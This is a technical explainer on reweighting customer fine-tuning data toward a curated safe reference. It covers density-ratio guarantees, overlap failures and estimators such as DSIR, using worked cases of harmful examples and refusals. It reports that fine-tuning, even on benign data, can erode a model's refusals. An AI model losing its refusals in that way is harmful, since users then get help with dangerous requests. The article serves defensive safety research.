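# What reweighting fine-tuning data toward a safe reference distribution can guarantee

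## What does it mean to reweight fine-tuning data toward a safe reference?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a general chat model to their own work, such as answering customers in a house style or writing code for an in-house system. They usually start from an aligned model, meaning one that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training.

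Reweighting is a proposed defence in which the provider of the fine-tuning service gives each of the customer's examples a weight. Examples with larger weights shape the model more. The provider chooses the weights so that the weighted data resemble a second collection of requests and answers, curated to be safe. Statisticians were already using the underlying technique in the early 1950s to estimate a quantity under one distribution from samples of another, according to the history in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018). The technique comes with theorems, which most ways of cleaning fine-tuning data lack. How much those theorems can help a provider who cares about refusals depends on some definitions.

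### Fine-tuning, log-loss and refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request x with a target answer y. Training raises the probability that the model gives y after x. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains that developers normally mask the request's tokens. The model therefore learns to produce answers, not to predict what users will ask.

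Training lowers the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, measured in nats. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 nats when it is 1/2, and 4.6 nats when it is 1/100, and it has no upper limit. Since the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, the token losses add up. A refusal of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has probability 0.12 and a loss of 2.1 nats. A bound in nats is hard to interpret without knowing whether it uses this sum or an average over tokens. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use the sum. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) divides it by the length of the answer, which gives 0.105 nats for the same refusal.

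Researchers measure refusal from a model's answers. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort each answer to a harmful request into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text. A model's harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests it complies with. This share does not always track log-loss. For example, a model that refuses in words unlike the target answer has a high loss even though it refused as it should.

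Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when no training example is harmful, as *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported for commonly used datasets. In an example from Cao and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to explain how to rob a bank, but began to plan the robbery after training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers.

### The weight as a ratio of two distributions

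Let P be the distribution from which the customer's examples come, and Q the distribution of the safe reference. Both are distributions over pairs of request and answer. The weight of an example is the density ratio

w(x, y) = Q(x, y) / P(x, y).

An example that is three times as likely under Q as under P has weight 3, and one that never occurs under Q has weight 0. With n examples and ℓ for the log-loss, fine-tuning then lowers the weighted loss

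(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

instead of the plain average. The reason for choosing this ratio over any other score of safety is a short cancellation. Averaging w · ℓ over P means summing P · (Q/P) · ℓ, and P drops out, which leaves the average loss over Q. The provider has only the customer's data and still gets, on average, the loss that the model would have on the safe reference.

The cancellation works only if everything possible under Q is also possible under P, a condition called overlap. Otherwise the ratio has a zero in its denominator for some examples, and no weight exists for them. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010), a standard source for the theory, uses P for the target and Q for the training data, the reverse of the usage here.

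Much of the theory also assumes covariate shift, which means that P and Q differ in their requests but give the same answers to the same request. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits the use of density ratios in this setting to Shimodaira (2000). The assumption is convenient because the weight then depends only on the request, as *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) notes. But it fits safety data poorly. A request for a bomb recipe is a good safety example if the answer is a refusal and a harmful one if the answer is the recipe. If the customer's data contain both answers and Q contains only the refusal, covariate shift fails, and the weight has to depend on the answer too.

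### One dataset in three versions

Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 examples, and take the proportions among them as the distribution P. (The number is the default size of the fine-tuning sets in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning*, as is the 10% of harmful examples in case A.)

In case A, 500 of the 5,000 examples are harmful requests with compliant answers. The safe reference, Q, is the same data without them. Each of the other 4,500 examples has probability 1/4,500 under Q and 1/5,000 under P, so its weight is 1.11. The harmful examples have probability 0 under Q, so their weight is 0.

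In case B, 50 of the examples, or 1%, are refusals of harmful requests and the rest are harmless. The provider wants a reference in which refusals make up half. Each refusal then has weight 0.50/0.01 = 50, and every other example has weight 0.50/0.99 = 0.505. The 50 refusals carry as much weight as the other 4,950 examples combined, and each refusal carries 1% of the total.

In case C, the data contain no harmful requests. Half of Q again consists of refusals, and the other half looks like the customer's data. The harmless examples have weight 0.5. The refusals can't be given a weight because none appear in the data.

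Two measures describe how far P is from Q in each case. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any event. The KL divergence of Q from P, written KL(Q‖P), is the average under Q of the logarithm of the weight. Case B can be treated as having two outcomes, "refusal" and "other", because P and Q differ only in how often each occurs. Their probabilities are 1% and 99% under P, and 50% each under Q. The total variation is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. The KL divergence is 0.5 · ln 50 + 0.5 · ln 0.505 = 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61 nats. KL divergence is not symmetric, and exchanging P and Q here gives 0.64 nats.

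| Case | Harmful requests among the 5,000 | Safe reference Q | Weights | Total variation | KL(Q‖P) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500, with compliant answers | the same data without them | 1.11 for harmless examples, 0 for harmful ones | 0.10 | 0.105 |
| B | 50, with refusals | half refusals | 50 for refusals, 0.505 for the rest | 0.49 | 1.61 |
| C | none | half refusals | 0.5 for harmless examples, none for refusals | 0.50 | infinite |

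Total variation is nearly the same in cases B and C, although weights exist for all of Q in case B and for only half of it in case C. The KL divergence separates the two cases because it is infinite whenever Q contains something that P lacks. A proof stated in total variation can therefore look reassuring even when weighting is impossible.

### Weighting, selecting and adding

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) lists "injection, filtration, or reweighting" as the ways to strengthen the safety part of the training data. All three raise the share of safe material that the model trains on, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

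Weighting keeps all 5,000 examples and multiplies each one's loss by its weight. Practitioners sometimes resample instead, drawing each example with probability proportional to its weight, which has the same effect on average. Neither method adds any examples the customer did not supply.

Selection keeps the examples with the highest weights and drops the others. In case A, this is equivalent to weighting if the weights are exact, because a weight of 0 removes an example and the common factor of 1.11 on the rest only rescales the loss. In case B, selection and weighting give different results. If the provider keeps the top 4,000 examples, all 50 refusals remain, but their share rises only from 1% to 1.25%. To bring refusals up to half by selection alone, the provider would have to drop 4,900 of the 5,000 examples. Selection is also useful when nobody has planted harmful examples. *DataShield*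 (2026), for instance, is a method for filtering out benign examples that degrade safety.

In case C, the provider has to add refusals from outside, because no weighting or dropping can produce a refusal from data without one. If the provider rescales the remaining weights of 0.5 so that they average 1, every example has weight 1 and the result is ordinary fine-tuning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found that adding 3% safety examples, a few hundred demonstrations, substantially improved the safety of models like LLaMA, but that adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that merely looked unsafe. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, and the model's answers to harmful prompts scored 2.37 on a harm scale from 0 to 4. Adding only 150 refusals, spread evenly over categories of harm, lowered the score to 1.19.

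Adding examples changes P, so it can also make weighting possible. If 150 refusals are added to the 5,000 examples of case C, refusals make up 2.9% of the data. If half of the reference is refusals, each refusal then gets a weight of about 17 and every other example gets 0.515. This works only if the added refusals cover the kinds of request in Q.

Published methods often combine these steps. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning* drops 1,000 of its 5,000 examples and then weights the losses of the other 4,000, using weights that are not density ratios. Its overall result is evidence about the two steps together, and theorems about density ratios do not cover the method.

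### What a guarantee has to specify

A guarantee is a proved inequality. To be useful, it has to specify the quantity it bounds, the distribution of requests that quantity refers to, the probability that the bound fails, and the assumptions of the proof. A measured drop in harmful compliance, however large, is not a guarantee, because it is a result about the models and prompts in one experiment.

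The simplest result of Cortes and colleagues has all of these. Take one fixed predictor and m independent training examples whose weights are at most M. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted loss on the examples differs from the true loss on the reference by at most

M · √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

For case A, with M = 1.11, m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.021. For case B, with M = 50, it is 0.96. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, so the bound in case B is nearly vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules out almost nothing. The assumptions are a problem even in case A. The proof takes the weights as known, and it requires a bounded loss, while log-loss has no upper limit. It also requires a predictor fixed before the examples are drawn, but a fine-tuned model is trained on the same examples the provider would use to compute the weighted loss. Cortes and colleagues extend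 the result to a choice among many predictors, but the margin is wider.

Which quantity a guarantee bounds matters just as much. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the "safety alignment gap", which is the model's average log-loss on the original safety data minus the lowest average that any model could reach there. In this setting, the provider adds a separate safety dataset to the customer's data and trains on both. Entesari and Fazlyab prove that a small rise in average loss can hide large rises on some examples. In their construction, the average can rise by only 0.1 nats while the loss on almost 10% of the safety examples rises by more than 1 nat each.

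The guarantee also depends on which requests Q contains, which is easy to overlook because the reference is already called "safe." In case A, Q contains no harmful requests, so even a perfect guarantee about the loss on Q would not cover how the model responds to someone who asks how to rob a bank. Only a reference that includes harmful requests, as in cases B and C, can support a claim about refusals. Even then, the claim covers only requests like those in Q, and people trying to get around a refusal have every reason to phrase theirs differently.

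A failure probability of δ = 0.05 means that the bound may be false for one in twenty of the samples the provider could have drawn, not that the model gives a harmful answer to one request in twenty. Chen and colleagues give no failure probability because their theorem compares whole distributions and leaves out the error from having a finite sample.

Some guarantees for large language models do specify every part. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify judges, which are models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They bound the judge's error on one chat model's answers to prompts from one distribution, with a failure probability of 0.05. The bound holds even though they train the judge on the same labelled sample they use to compute it. The proof assumes that this sample and the later traffic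 come from the same distribution, and that the chat model's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt don't change. Any change that alters the distribution of answers, such as fine-tuning the chat model, requires a new calculation.

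## When do weights recover the loss on the reference?

Fix a model, and write E_P for an average over P and E_Q for an average over Q. The cancellation behind the density ratio then takes the form

E_P[w · ℓ] = Σ P(x, y) · (Q(x, y) / P(x, y)) · ℓ(x, y) = Σ Q(x, y) · ℓ(x, y),

where the sums run over the pairs that are possible under P, since no other pair has a weight. The average loss on the reference, E_Q[ℓ], is the same sum over every pair that is possible under Q. Therefore

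E_P[w · ℓ] = E_Q[ℓ] − (the part of E_Q[ℓ] that comes from pairs P lacks).

If P contains every pair that Q contains, the last term is zero and the two averages are equal. Statisticians call this the change-of-measure or importance-sampling identity. Pairs that occur only under P don't affect this equality, because their weight is 0.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used the identity to fit models. The method multiplies each observation's log-likelihood, which is the negative of its log-loss, by a weight and then maximises the sum. Shimodaira showed that the density ratio of the inputs is the best weight in large samples if the family of models does not contain the true relationship. The numerical examples use polynomial regression, where the reason is easy to picture. A straight line can't follow a curve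 everywhere, so the best line depends on where the data lie. Without weights, the fit settles on the best model for the training distribution, which, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes, can differ drastically from the best model for the target. (If the family does contain the truth, Shimodaira found that ordinary unweighted fitting is optimal in large samples, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) extends that finding.)

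The identity is easy to check in case A. Suppose the model's average loss is 30 nats on the 4,500 harmless examples and 60 nats on the 500 harmful answers, to which an aligned model gives low probability. The plain average is 33 nats. The weighted average is 0.9 × 1.11 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 × 60 = 30 nats, which is the loss on the reference.

In case B, suppose the loss is 2 nats on the refusals and 30 nats on everything else. The plain average is 29.72 nats. The weighted average is 0.01 × 50 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.505 × 30 = 16 nats, which matches the loss on a reference that is half refusals, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30. Now suppose that fine-tuning raises the loss on refusals to 12 nats and leaves the loss on everything else at 30. The plain average rises only to 29.82 nats, which a provider could easily miss, but the weighted average rises to 21.

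A provider who already holds the safe reference could compute the loss on it directly, so the identity is useful only if the customer's data add something. In much of the covariate-shift literature, the researcher has target inputs without answers, and the training data supply the answers. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, study a situation closer to the provider's. They have a small sample of inputs and answers from the target and a much larger training set, and they want the weighted training set to produce a better model than the small sample could alone.

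### When the data contain no refusals

Case C violates the overlap condition, and no choice of weights can fix this. Refusals of harmful requests have probability 0.5 under Q but 0 under any weighting of the customer's data, so the total variation distance between Q and the weighted data is at least 0.5.

Fang and colleagues prove that without overlap the weighted loss is strictly below the target loss for every model, provided that the loss is always positive. In case C, with the numbers from case B, the harmless half of the reference contributes 15 nats to the weighted loss and the refusals contribute nothing. The weighted loss is therefore 15 nats whatever the model's loss on refusals is, while the true loss on Q is 16 nats if the model's loss on refusals is 2, and 115 nats if it is 200.

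How the trained model responds to harmful requests then depends on how it generalises from harmless ones. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four coloured squares, in which a classifier predicts the colour of a point from its position. The training points all come from the two squares on the left, one red and one blue. If the squares on the right repeat the colours of their neighbours, a weighted classifier extends its boundary across the grid and does well. If the colours on the right are swapped, the same classifier gets every point there wrong, and its accuracy over the whole grid is 50%. The training data and weights are identical in both versions. An aligned model starts out refusing harmful requests, so case C may not end as badly as the swapped grid, but the identity gives no reason to expect either outcome.

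Fang and colleagues restore the equality by adding target data for the missing part. In case C, half the average loss on the customer's examples plus half the average loss on a separate set of refusals is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16 nats. The refusals must come from the reference.

Partial gaps are probably more common than a complete absence. Suppose the 50 refusals in case B all concern drug doses, and such requests make up a tenth of the harmful requests in Q. The other nine tenths, or 45% of the whole reference, have no counterpart in the customer's data, so reweighting can't bring the total variation below 0.45, even though the data contain refusals.

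### The same answer to the same request

Many methods compute the weight from something simpler than the full pair of request and answer, such as the request alone. Call this simpler description s. The weight is then Q(s)/P(s), and averaging the weighted loss over P gives

Σ Q(s) · E_P[ℓ | s],

where E_P[ℓ | s] is the average loss under P among examples with description s. The weights have corrected how often each description occurs, but the losses within each description still come from P. The result equals the loss on Q if, for each s, the average loss is the same under P and Q. When s is the request, covariate shift guarantees this.

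When refusal data violate that assumption, weighting can do harm. In case A, harmful requests make up 10% of the 5,000 examples. If refusals of these same requests make up half of the reference Q, weighting on requests alone gives each harmful request weight 5. But the customer's data pair these requests with compliant answers, so half of the weighted data now train the model to comply with harmful requests, compared with 10% before, which is worse than not reweighting at all.

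Weighting on request and answer together avoids this by giving the compliant pairs weight 0, since they have probability 0 under Q. But if the data contain no refusals to replace them, the provider is back in case C. Weighting on pairs fully fixes the problem only if the customer's data already contain refusals of the same requests. Suppose 50 of the 500 harmful requests came with refusals, and these 50 are typical of the harmful requests in Q. Weighting on pairs then gives each refusal a weight of 50, each harmless example 0.556 and each compliant answer 0.

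| Examples | Share of the data | Share of Q | Share after weighting on requests | Share after weighting on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 harmful requests, answered | 9% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| 50 harmful requests, refused | 1% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 4,500 harmless requests | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A check for overlap that looks only at requests would miss the problem. In their practical method, Fang and colleagues check only whether an input could have come from the training data. They ignore the answer because they consider cases where only the answers differ to be very rare. That may be true of the image datasets in their experiments, but not of fine-tuning data, where the provider fears harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

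The description s can also be a numerical representation of the text, and usually is when a language model helps to compute the weights. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that two distributions may differ in ways that the representation does not capture or that the text itself does not record, such as who wrote it. To test the consequences, they used the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark (the source) to estimate its performance on altered versions of such problems (the target). They computed the estimate using density ratios together with a second model that predicts the loss. It was too optimistic when the alterations were superficial, and more so when they changed the logic of the problem.

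### Why overlap is hard to satisfy in long texts

A more detailed description should make it more plausible that the losses match within each description, but it makes overlap less plausible. In case B, suppose the loss is 2 nats on the 50 refusals about drug doses and averages 12 nats over the refusals in Q. If the weights depend only on whether an example is a refusal, overlap appears to hold, but the weighted loss is 16 nats when the true loss on Q is 21. If the weights also depend on the topic, overlap fails because the fine-tuning data has no refusals on some of the topics in Q.

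D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, analysed this tension for medical and social studies that compare treated and untreated people. Recording more facts about each person makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes it easier to predict who received the treatment. Their results carry over if we treat the safe reference Q as the treated group and the customer's data P as the untreated group. If we mix equal numbers of examples from Q and P, and e is the probability that an example with given features came from Q, then the example's weight is e/(1 − e). Strict overlap means that e stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above 0, which keeps the weights within fixed limits. For example, an η of 1/51 keeps every weight between 1/50 and 50.

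D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can tell the two sources apart with accuracy above 1 − η, which is 98% here. Weighting towards Q needs only the upper limit on the weights. With that limit alone, at least 1/50 of the two distributions must coincide, and any classifier errs on half of that part, so the highest possible accuracy is 99%. Conversely, if a classifier can tell a customer's support tickets from a curated safety set with 99.9% accuracy on fresh examples, which would not be surprising, some weights must be at least 500.

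Case B looks much easier by this test. Half of its reference resembles the customer's data, and no classifier that sees only whether an example is a refusal can be right more than 74.5% of the time. But if the provider's staff wrote the refusals in Q in a house style unlike the customer's, a classifier with access to the full text could recognise them by that style, and the true weights would have to reflect it even if style has nothing to do with safety. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that the density ratio has to account for a shift in every feature, including those irrelevant to the answer.

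Longer texts make this worse. If no weight exceeds 50, KL(Q‖P) can't exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The divergence is a sum with one term per feature, which measures how much that feature adds to the divergence of the features before it. Each additional feature can therefore increase the divergence, but the limit stays the same. For text, the features can be the tokens in order. Over 200 tokens, 3.9 nats is about 0.02 nats per token. If P and Q differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the total is 20 nats, and some weights must be at least e²⁰, or about 485 million.

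The main theorem of D'Amour and colleagues limits the average difference between the feature means of P and Q. If there are 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the weights stay between 1/50 and 50, the average difference can be at most 0.07 standard deviations per feature. With 100 features, the limit is 0.69. The limit need not shrink as features are added if they are strongly correlated, as they are when a few underlying factors drive most of them. Words in a text are correlated, so the theorem may be less restrictive for text than these figures suggest.

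Trimming, which means dropping the examples that lack a counterpart, can restore overlap, but it can leave few examples. If a classifier reaches 99.9% accuracy, at most about 5% of the mixed examples can have weights between 1/50 and 50. Trimming also changes the target, so any guarantee would cover only the part of the safe reference that remains.

A better solution is to find a short description of each example that captures all of the differences between P and Q. D'Amour and colleagues show that overlap in such a description is enough for overlap in the full set of features. Case B relies on this, because its weights of 50 and 0.505 are right for the full text only if the text of refusals has the same distribution under P and Q, and the text of the other examples does too. Jiao and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough under covariate shift. The identity holds if the description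 keeps everything in the request that bears on the answer, even if it discards other differences.

Finding a representation with this property can be hard. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, recommend reducing the number of features before weighting, but warn that the same-answer assumption may no longer hold afterwards. Good overlap in a representation can also be misleading. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, most of the weaker text models showed almost perfect overlap between the original problems and those with altered logic, apparently because their representations did not capture the difference.

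### Known weights and a fixed model

The weights in cases A and B are exact only because the cases assume that someone has correctly sorted all 5,000 examples and decided what Q should contain, whereas a provider normally has to estimate the weights. If the provider uses weights v instead of w, the weighted average is still an exact loss, up to a constant factor, but on a different reference, where each example's probability is proportional to v · P. For example, if a refusal detector in case B misses 10 of the 50 refusals and the provider weights those 10 like ordinary examples, refusals make up 44.5% of the weighted data instead of 50%. Fang and colleagues know of no unbiased way to estimate the weights, though some estimates converge to the right values as the samples grow.

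The identity also requires the model to be chosen independently of the data, as does the simplest bound of Cortes and colleagues. After fine-tuning, the weighted loss on the training examples underestimates the model's true loss on Q. Suppose 1,000 candidate models have the same true loss on Q, and their estimated losses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 nat. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 3.2 nats below the true loss. Memorisation is an extreme form of the same problem. A model could learn the 50 refusals in case B word for word, bringing their loss close to 0, while its loss on refusals of other requests stays high.

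The arithmetic for cases A and B holds for any model, trained or not, because it takes P to be the 5,000 examples themselves. Q is then a reweighting of the same examples, and its refusals are the 50 in the file. The difficulty applies once the provider wants to learn about new requests, because it then has to treat the 5,000 as a sample from a wider distribution P. The average over the sample only approximates the average over P, and the approximation is least reliable for the model that was trained on that sample.

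Several further arguments can close the gap. The simplest is to set some examples aside and compute the weighted loss on them after training. The trained model doesn't depend on these examples, so it can be treated as fixed, although 1,000 examples set aside in case B would contain only about 10 refusals. Jiao and colleagues use separate parts of their data to learn the representation, estimate the weights and fit the predictor. The representation and weights are therefore fixed while the predictor is fitted, and for the predictor itself they rely on a limit on the size of the network. The argument for Shimodaira's estimate is asymptotic. According to *Stratified Learning* (2021), the estimate converges to the model with the lowest loss on the target as the sample grows.

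Training that uses each example only once is a partial exception, because the current model has not yet been trained on the next batch. With exact weights, the expected gradient on that batch therefore equals the gradient of the loss on Q. This no longer holds from the second pass over the data.

### What the identity gives when its conditions hold

The average weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss on Q if the data cover the reference, the weights are exact, the weights either use the request and answer together or rest on a valid same-answer assumption, and the provider evaluates the model on examples not used to train it. The estimate's error depends on the number of examples and the size of the weights. Under these conditions, the difference between two models' weighted losses also estimates the difference between their losses on Q. In case B, a provider could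 detect the rise from 16 to 21 nats using only the customer's data.

The proof does not depend on log-loss. The provider could have the model answer the requests in the held-out examples and score each answer 1 if it complies with a harmful request and 0 otherwise. The weighted average of these scores would estimate how often the model complies with harmful requests across Q. Training lowers log-loss instead, and a small share of the examples can account for most of a rise in average log-loss, as in Entesari and Fazlyab's construction.

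## How are the weights estimated from text?

A provider has the customer's examples and a sample from the safe reference, but no formula for the probability of an example under P or Q. One approach is to fit a probability model to each collection and divide the estimate of Q by the estimate of P. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, warn that this tends to perform poorly because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions. Dividing by an estimate is also likely to enlarge the error, as *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) notes. If an example has probability 1 in 10,000 under P and the fitted model puts it at 1 in 40,000, the weight is four times too large. Many methods therefore estimate the ratio without estimating either density.

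### From a classifier to a weight

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, obtain the ratio from a classifier. They applied it to inputs alone, but the same algebra works for pairs of request and answer. The provider mixes the two collections, labels each example with its origin and trains a classifier to predict the label. Let e be the predicted probability that an example came from the reference, and let n_Q and n_P be the numbers of reference and customer examples. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives

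e = n_Q · Q(x, y) / (n_Q · Q(x, y) + n_P · P(x, y)).

The odds, e/(1 − e), therefore equal w multiplied by n_Q/n_P. Solving for the weight gives

w(x, y) = (n_P / n_Q) · e / (1 − e).

The first factor corrects for the sizes of the two samples. Suppose that in case B the provider compares 1,000 reference examples, half of them refusals, with the customer's 5,000 examples.

| Examples | In the reference sample | In the customer's data | Probability e | Odds | Weight (odds × 5) |
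|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 50 | 0.909 | 10 | 50 |
| Everything else | 500 | 4,950 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.505 |

The last column matches the exact weights. Without the correction, every weight would be a fifth of its proper size. Scaling every weight by the same factor makes no difference if the provider then rescales them to average 1, but it does matter if the provider caps them at a fixed value first.

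The method needs accurate probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than accurate classification. If the classifier gave refusals a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.909, it would classify every example as before, but the weight of a refusal would rise from 50 to 95. A large network could also overfit by memorising which examples came from the customer and giving each a probability near 0, which would push all the weights near 0. The provider can avoid this by computing each weight with a classifier that was not trained on that example.

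### Matching averages and fitting the ratio directly

Kernel mean matching, which Huang, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, introduced, needs no classifier. It looks for weights that make the average features of the customer's data equal those of the reference. If Φ turns an example into a list of features, the method chooses the weights v₁, v₂, … to minimise

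‖ (1/n_P) · Σ vᵢ Φ(customer example i) − (1/n_Q) · Σ Φ(reference example j) ‖²,

with every weight between 0 and a limit U, and their average close to 1. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two examples, and it allows Φ to contain infinitely many features without listing them. With a suitable kernel, Bickel and colleagues explain, matching the means in this space matches all moments of the two distributions. The limit U matters in case B. If U is 10, refusals can make up only 10% of the weighted data, however good the features are.

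KLIEP, from Sugiyama and colleagues, fits a formula v for the weight. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) writes this formula as a sum of fixed non-negative functions with adjustable coefficients. KLIEP chooses the coefficients to maximise the average of ln v over the reference sample, while keeping the average of v over the customer's data at 1. This minimises the KL divergence of Q from the weighted data, which equals KL(Q‖P) minus the average of ln v under Q. In case B, with one weight for refusals and one for everything else, the maximum is the 1.61 nats calculated earlier, reached when refusals have weight 50 and everything else has weight 0.505. In case C, no customer example is a refusal, so the constraint doesn't limit the weight of refusals and the objective has no maximum. Smooth functions would stop this growth in practice, but the weight would then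 reflect the choice of functions more than the data.

Least-squares importance fitting minimises half the average squared difference between v and the true weight w under P. The true weight is unknown, but the change-of-measure identity removes it. Expanding the square leaves

½ · E_P[v²] − E_Q[v]

plus a constant, and the provider can estimate both averages from the two samples. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, give a solution in closed form, which makes the method fast. They can also compute analytically how well the fit predicts each example when that example is left out. (Preference training has a similar vocabulary: Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, call safety alignment "density ratio matching", but their ratios are between model policies, meaning the probabilities that models give to answers, and not weights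 on fine-tuning data.)

According to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), KLIEP and least-squares fitting typically use kernel models whose basis functions the researcher chooses in advance. For text, the researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which similarities between examples count.

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the accuracy of all these methods also deteriorates significantly when P and Q are far apart. It describes one remedy, telescoping, which places a chain of intermediate distributions between P and Q and estimates the ratio for each step. For example, a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million, becomes a product of ten ratios of about 7.4, each of which is much easier to estimate. However, estimating a weight of 485 million accurately does not make it any easier for the provider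 to use.

### DSIR: weights from word counts

In *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) introduce DSIR, a method for choosing pretraining documents that resemble a target collection. DSIR estimates two densities, and avoids the usual difficulty of doing so by reducing each text to simple counts. For fine-tuning data, the provider could treat each request and its answer as one document.

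DSIR first lists the single words (unigrams) and pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) in a text. For example, "Alice is eating" gives five items: "Alice", "is", "eating", "Alice is" and "is eating". A hash function assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets, so the text becomes a list of 10,000 counts, one per bucket. Unrelated items sometimes share a bucket, which adds some noise.

The next step fits two models by counting. One contains the share q_j of all items in the reference that fall into bucket j, and the other contains the corresponding share p_j for the raw data, here the customer's. Both models treat a text as a bag of independent items, so its probability is the product of its items' shares. If c_j is the text's count for bucket j, its weight satisfies

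ln w = Σ c_j · ln(q_j / p_j).

Finally, DSIR draws k texts without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. To do this, it adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each text's ln w and keeps the k texts with the highest totals.

The method takes little compute. Xie and colleagues used it to select 100 million documents from the Pile, a very large text collection, in 4.5 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores. They also continued pretraining a model called RoBERTa on selected data and tested it on eight classification tasks. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, was 83.8 with DSIR and 82.6 with random selection. Weights from classifiers gave about 83.2, even after the researchers calibrated the probabilities. These gaps are small, and scores on some tasks varied by several points between runs. But the counting approach also needed less tuning,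 and the researchers suggest it may do better when the target sample is small, as a curated safe reference is likely to be.

Xie and colleagues prove that, if the weights are correct up to a constant factor, the features of the selected texts follow the target distribution in the limit as the raw collection grows and k stays fixed. The result covers only the counts, so two collections could have identical counts and still differ in meaning. It also need not hold for a finite collection. In case B, a draw of 1,000 examples without replacement can contain at most 50 refusals, or 5%, whatever the weights are.

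### What word counts miss

"I cannot help you pick this lock" and "I can help you pick this lock" each have 13 unigrams and bigrams, and they share 10. Only the three in each that contain "cannot" or "can" distinguish the refusal from the compliant answer. That may be enough if refusals in the reference use stock phrases that are rare in the customer's data. But a support agent who writes "I cannot help you with refunds" uses the same phrases, and a compliant answer that opens with a warning may share many words with a refusal.

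Two sentences can give opposite advice and still have identical unigram and bigram counts. The sentence "You should never mix bleach with ammonia but you should always mix bleach with water" has the same counts as the version with "never" and "always" exchanged. DSIR therefore gives both the same weight for any reference, although the first is a standard safety warning and following the second would produce poisonous fumes. Xie and colleagues say that n-grams capture only "a superficial word-level overlap".

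Length distorts the weights too. The logarithm of the weight is a sum over items, and for typical raw text the terms are negative on average. Longer documents therefore tend to score lower, and selection favours short ones, as *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out. Xie and colleagues largely avoided this by cutting the Pile into pieces of 128 words. A provider can't cut up answers so easily. Refusals are often short, so DSIR might favour them, and one-line answers unrelated to safety, partly for their length. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* also tested a variant that averages the terms instead of adding them. This reduces the preference for short texts, but the result is no longer a density ratio, so the change-of-measure identity doesn't apply to it.

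Treating items as independent can also make weights far too large. If a text has 200 items and each is 10% more common in the reference than in the customer's data, its weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. Neighbouring words depend on each other, and every bigram repeats information from two unigrams, so the weight counts much of the same evidence several times. A harmless example can also get a weight of 0 if it contains a customer's product name that never appears in the reference, unless the provider adjusts the counts to avoid zeros.

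### Weights in a model's representation space

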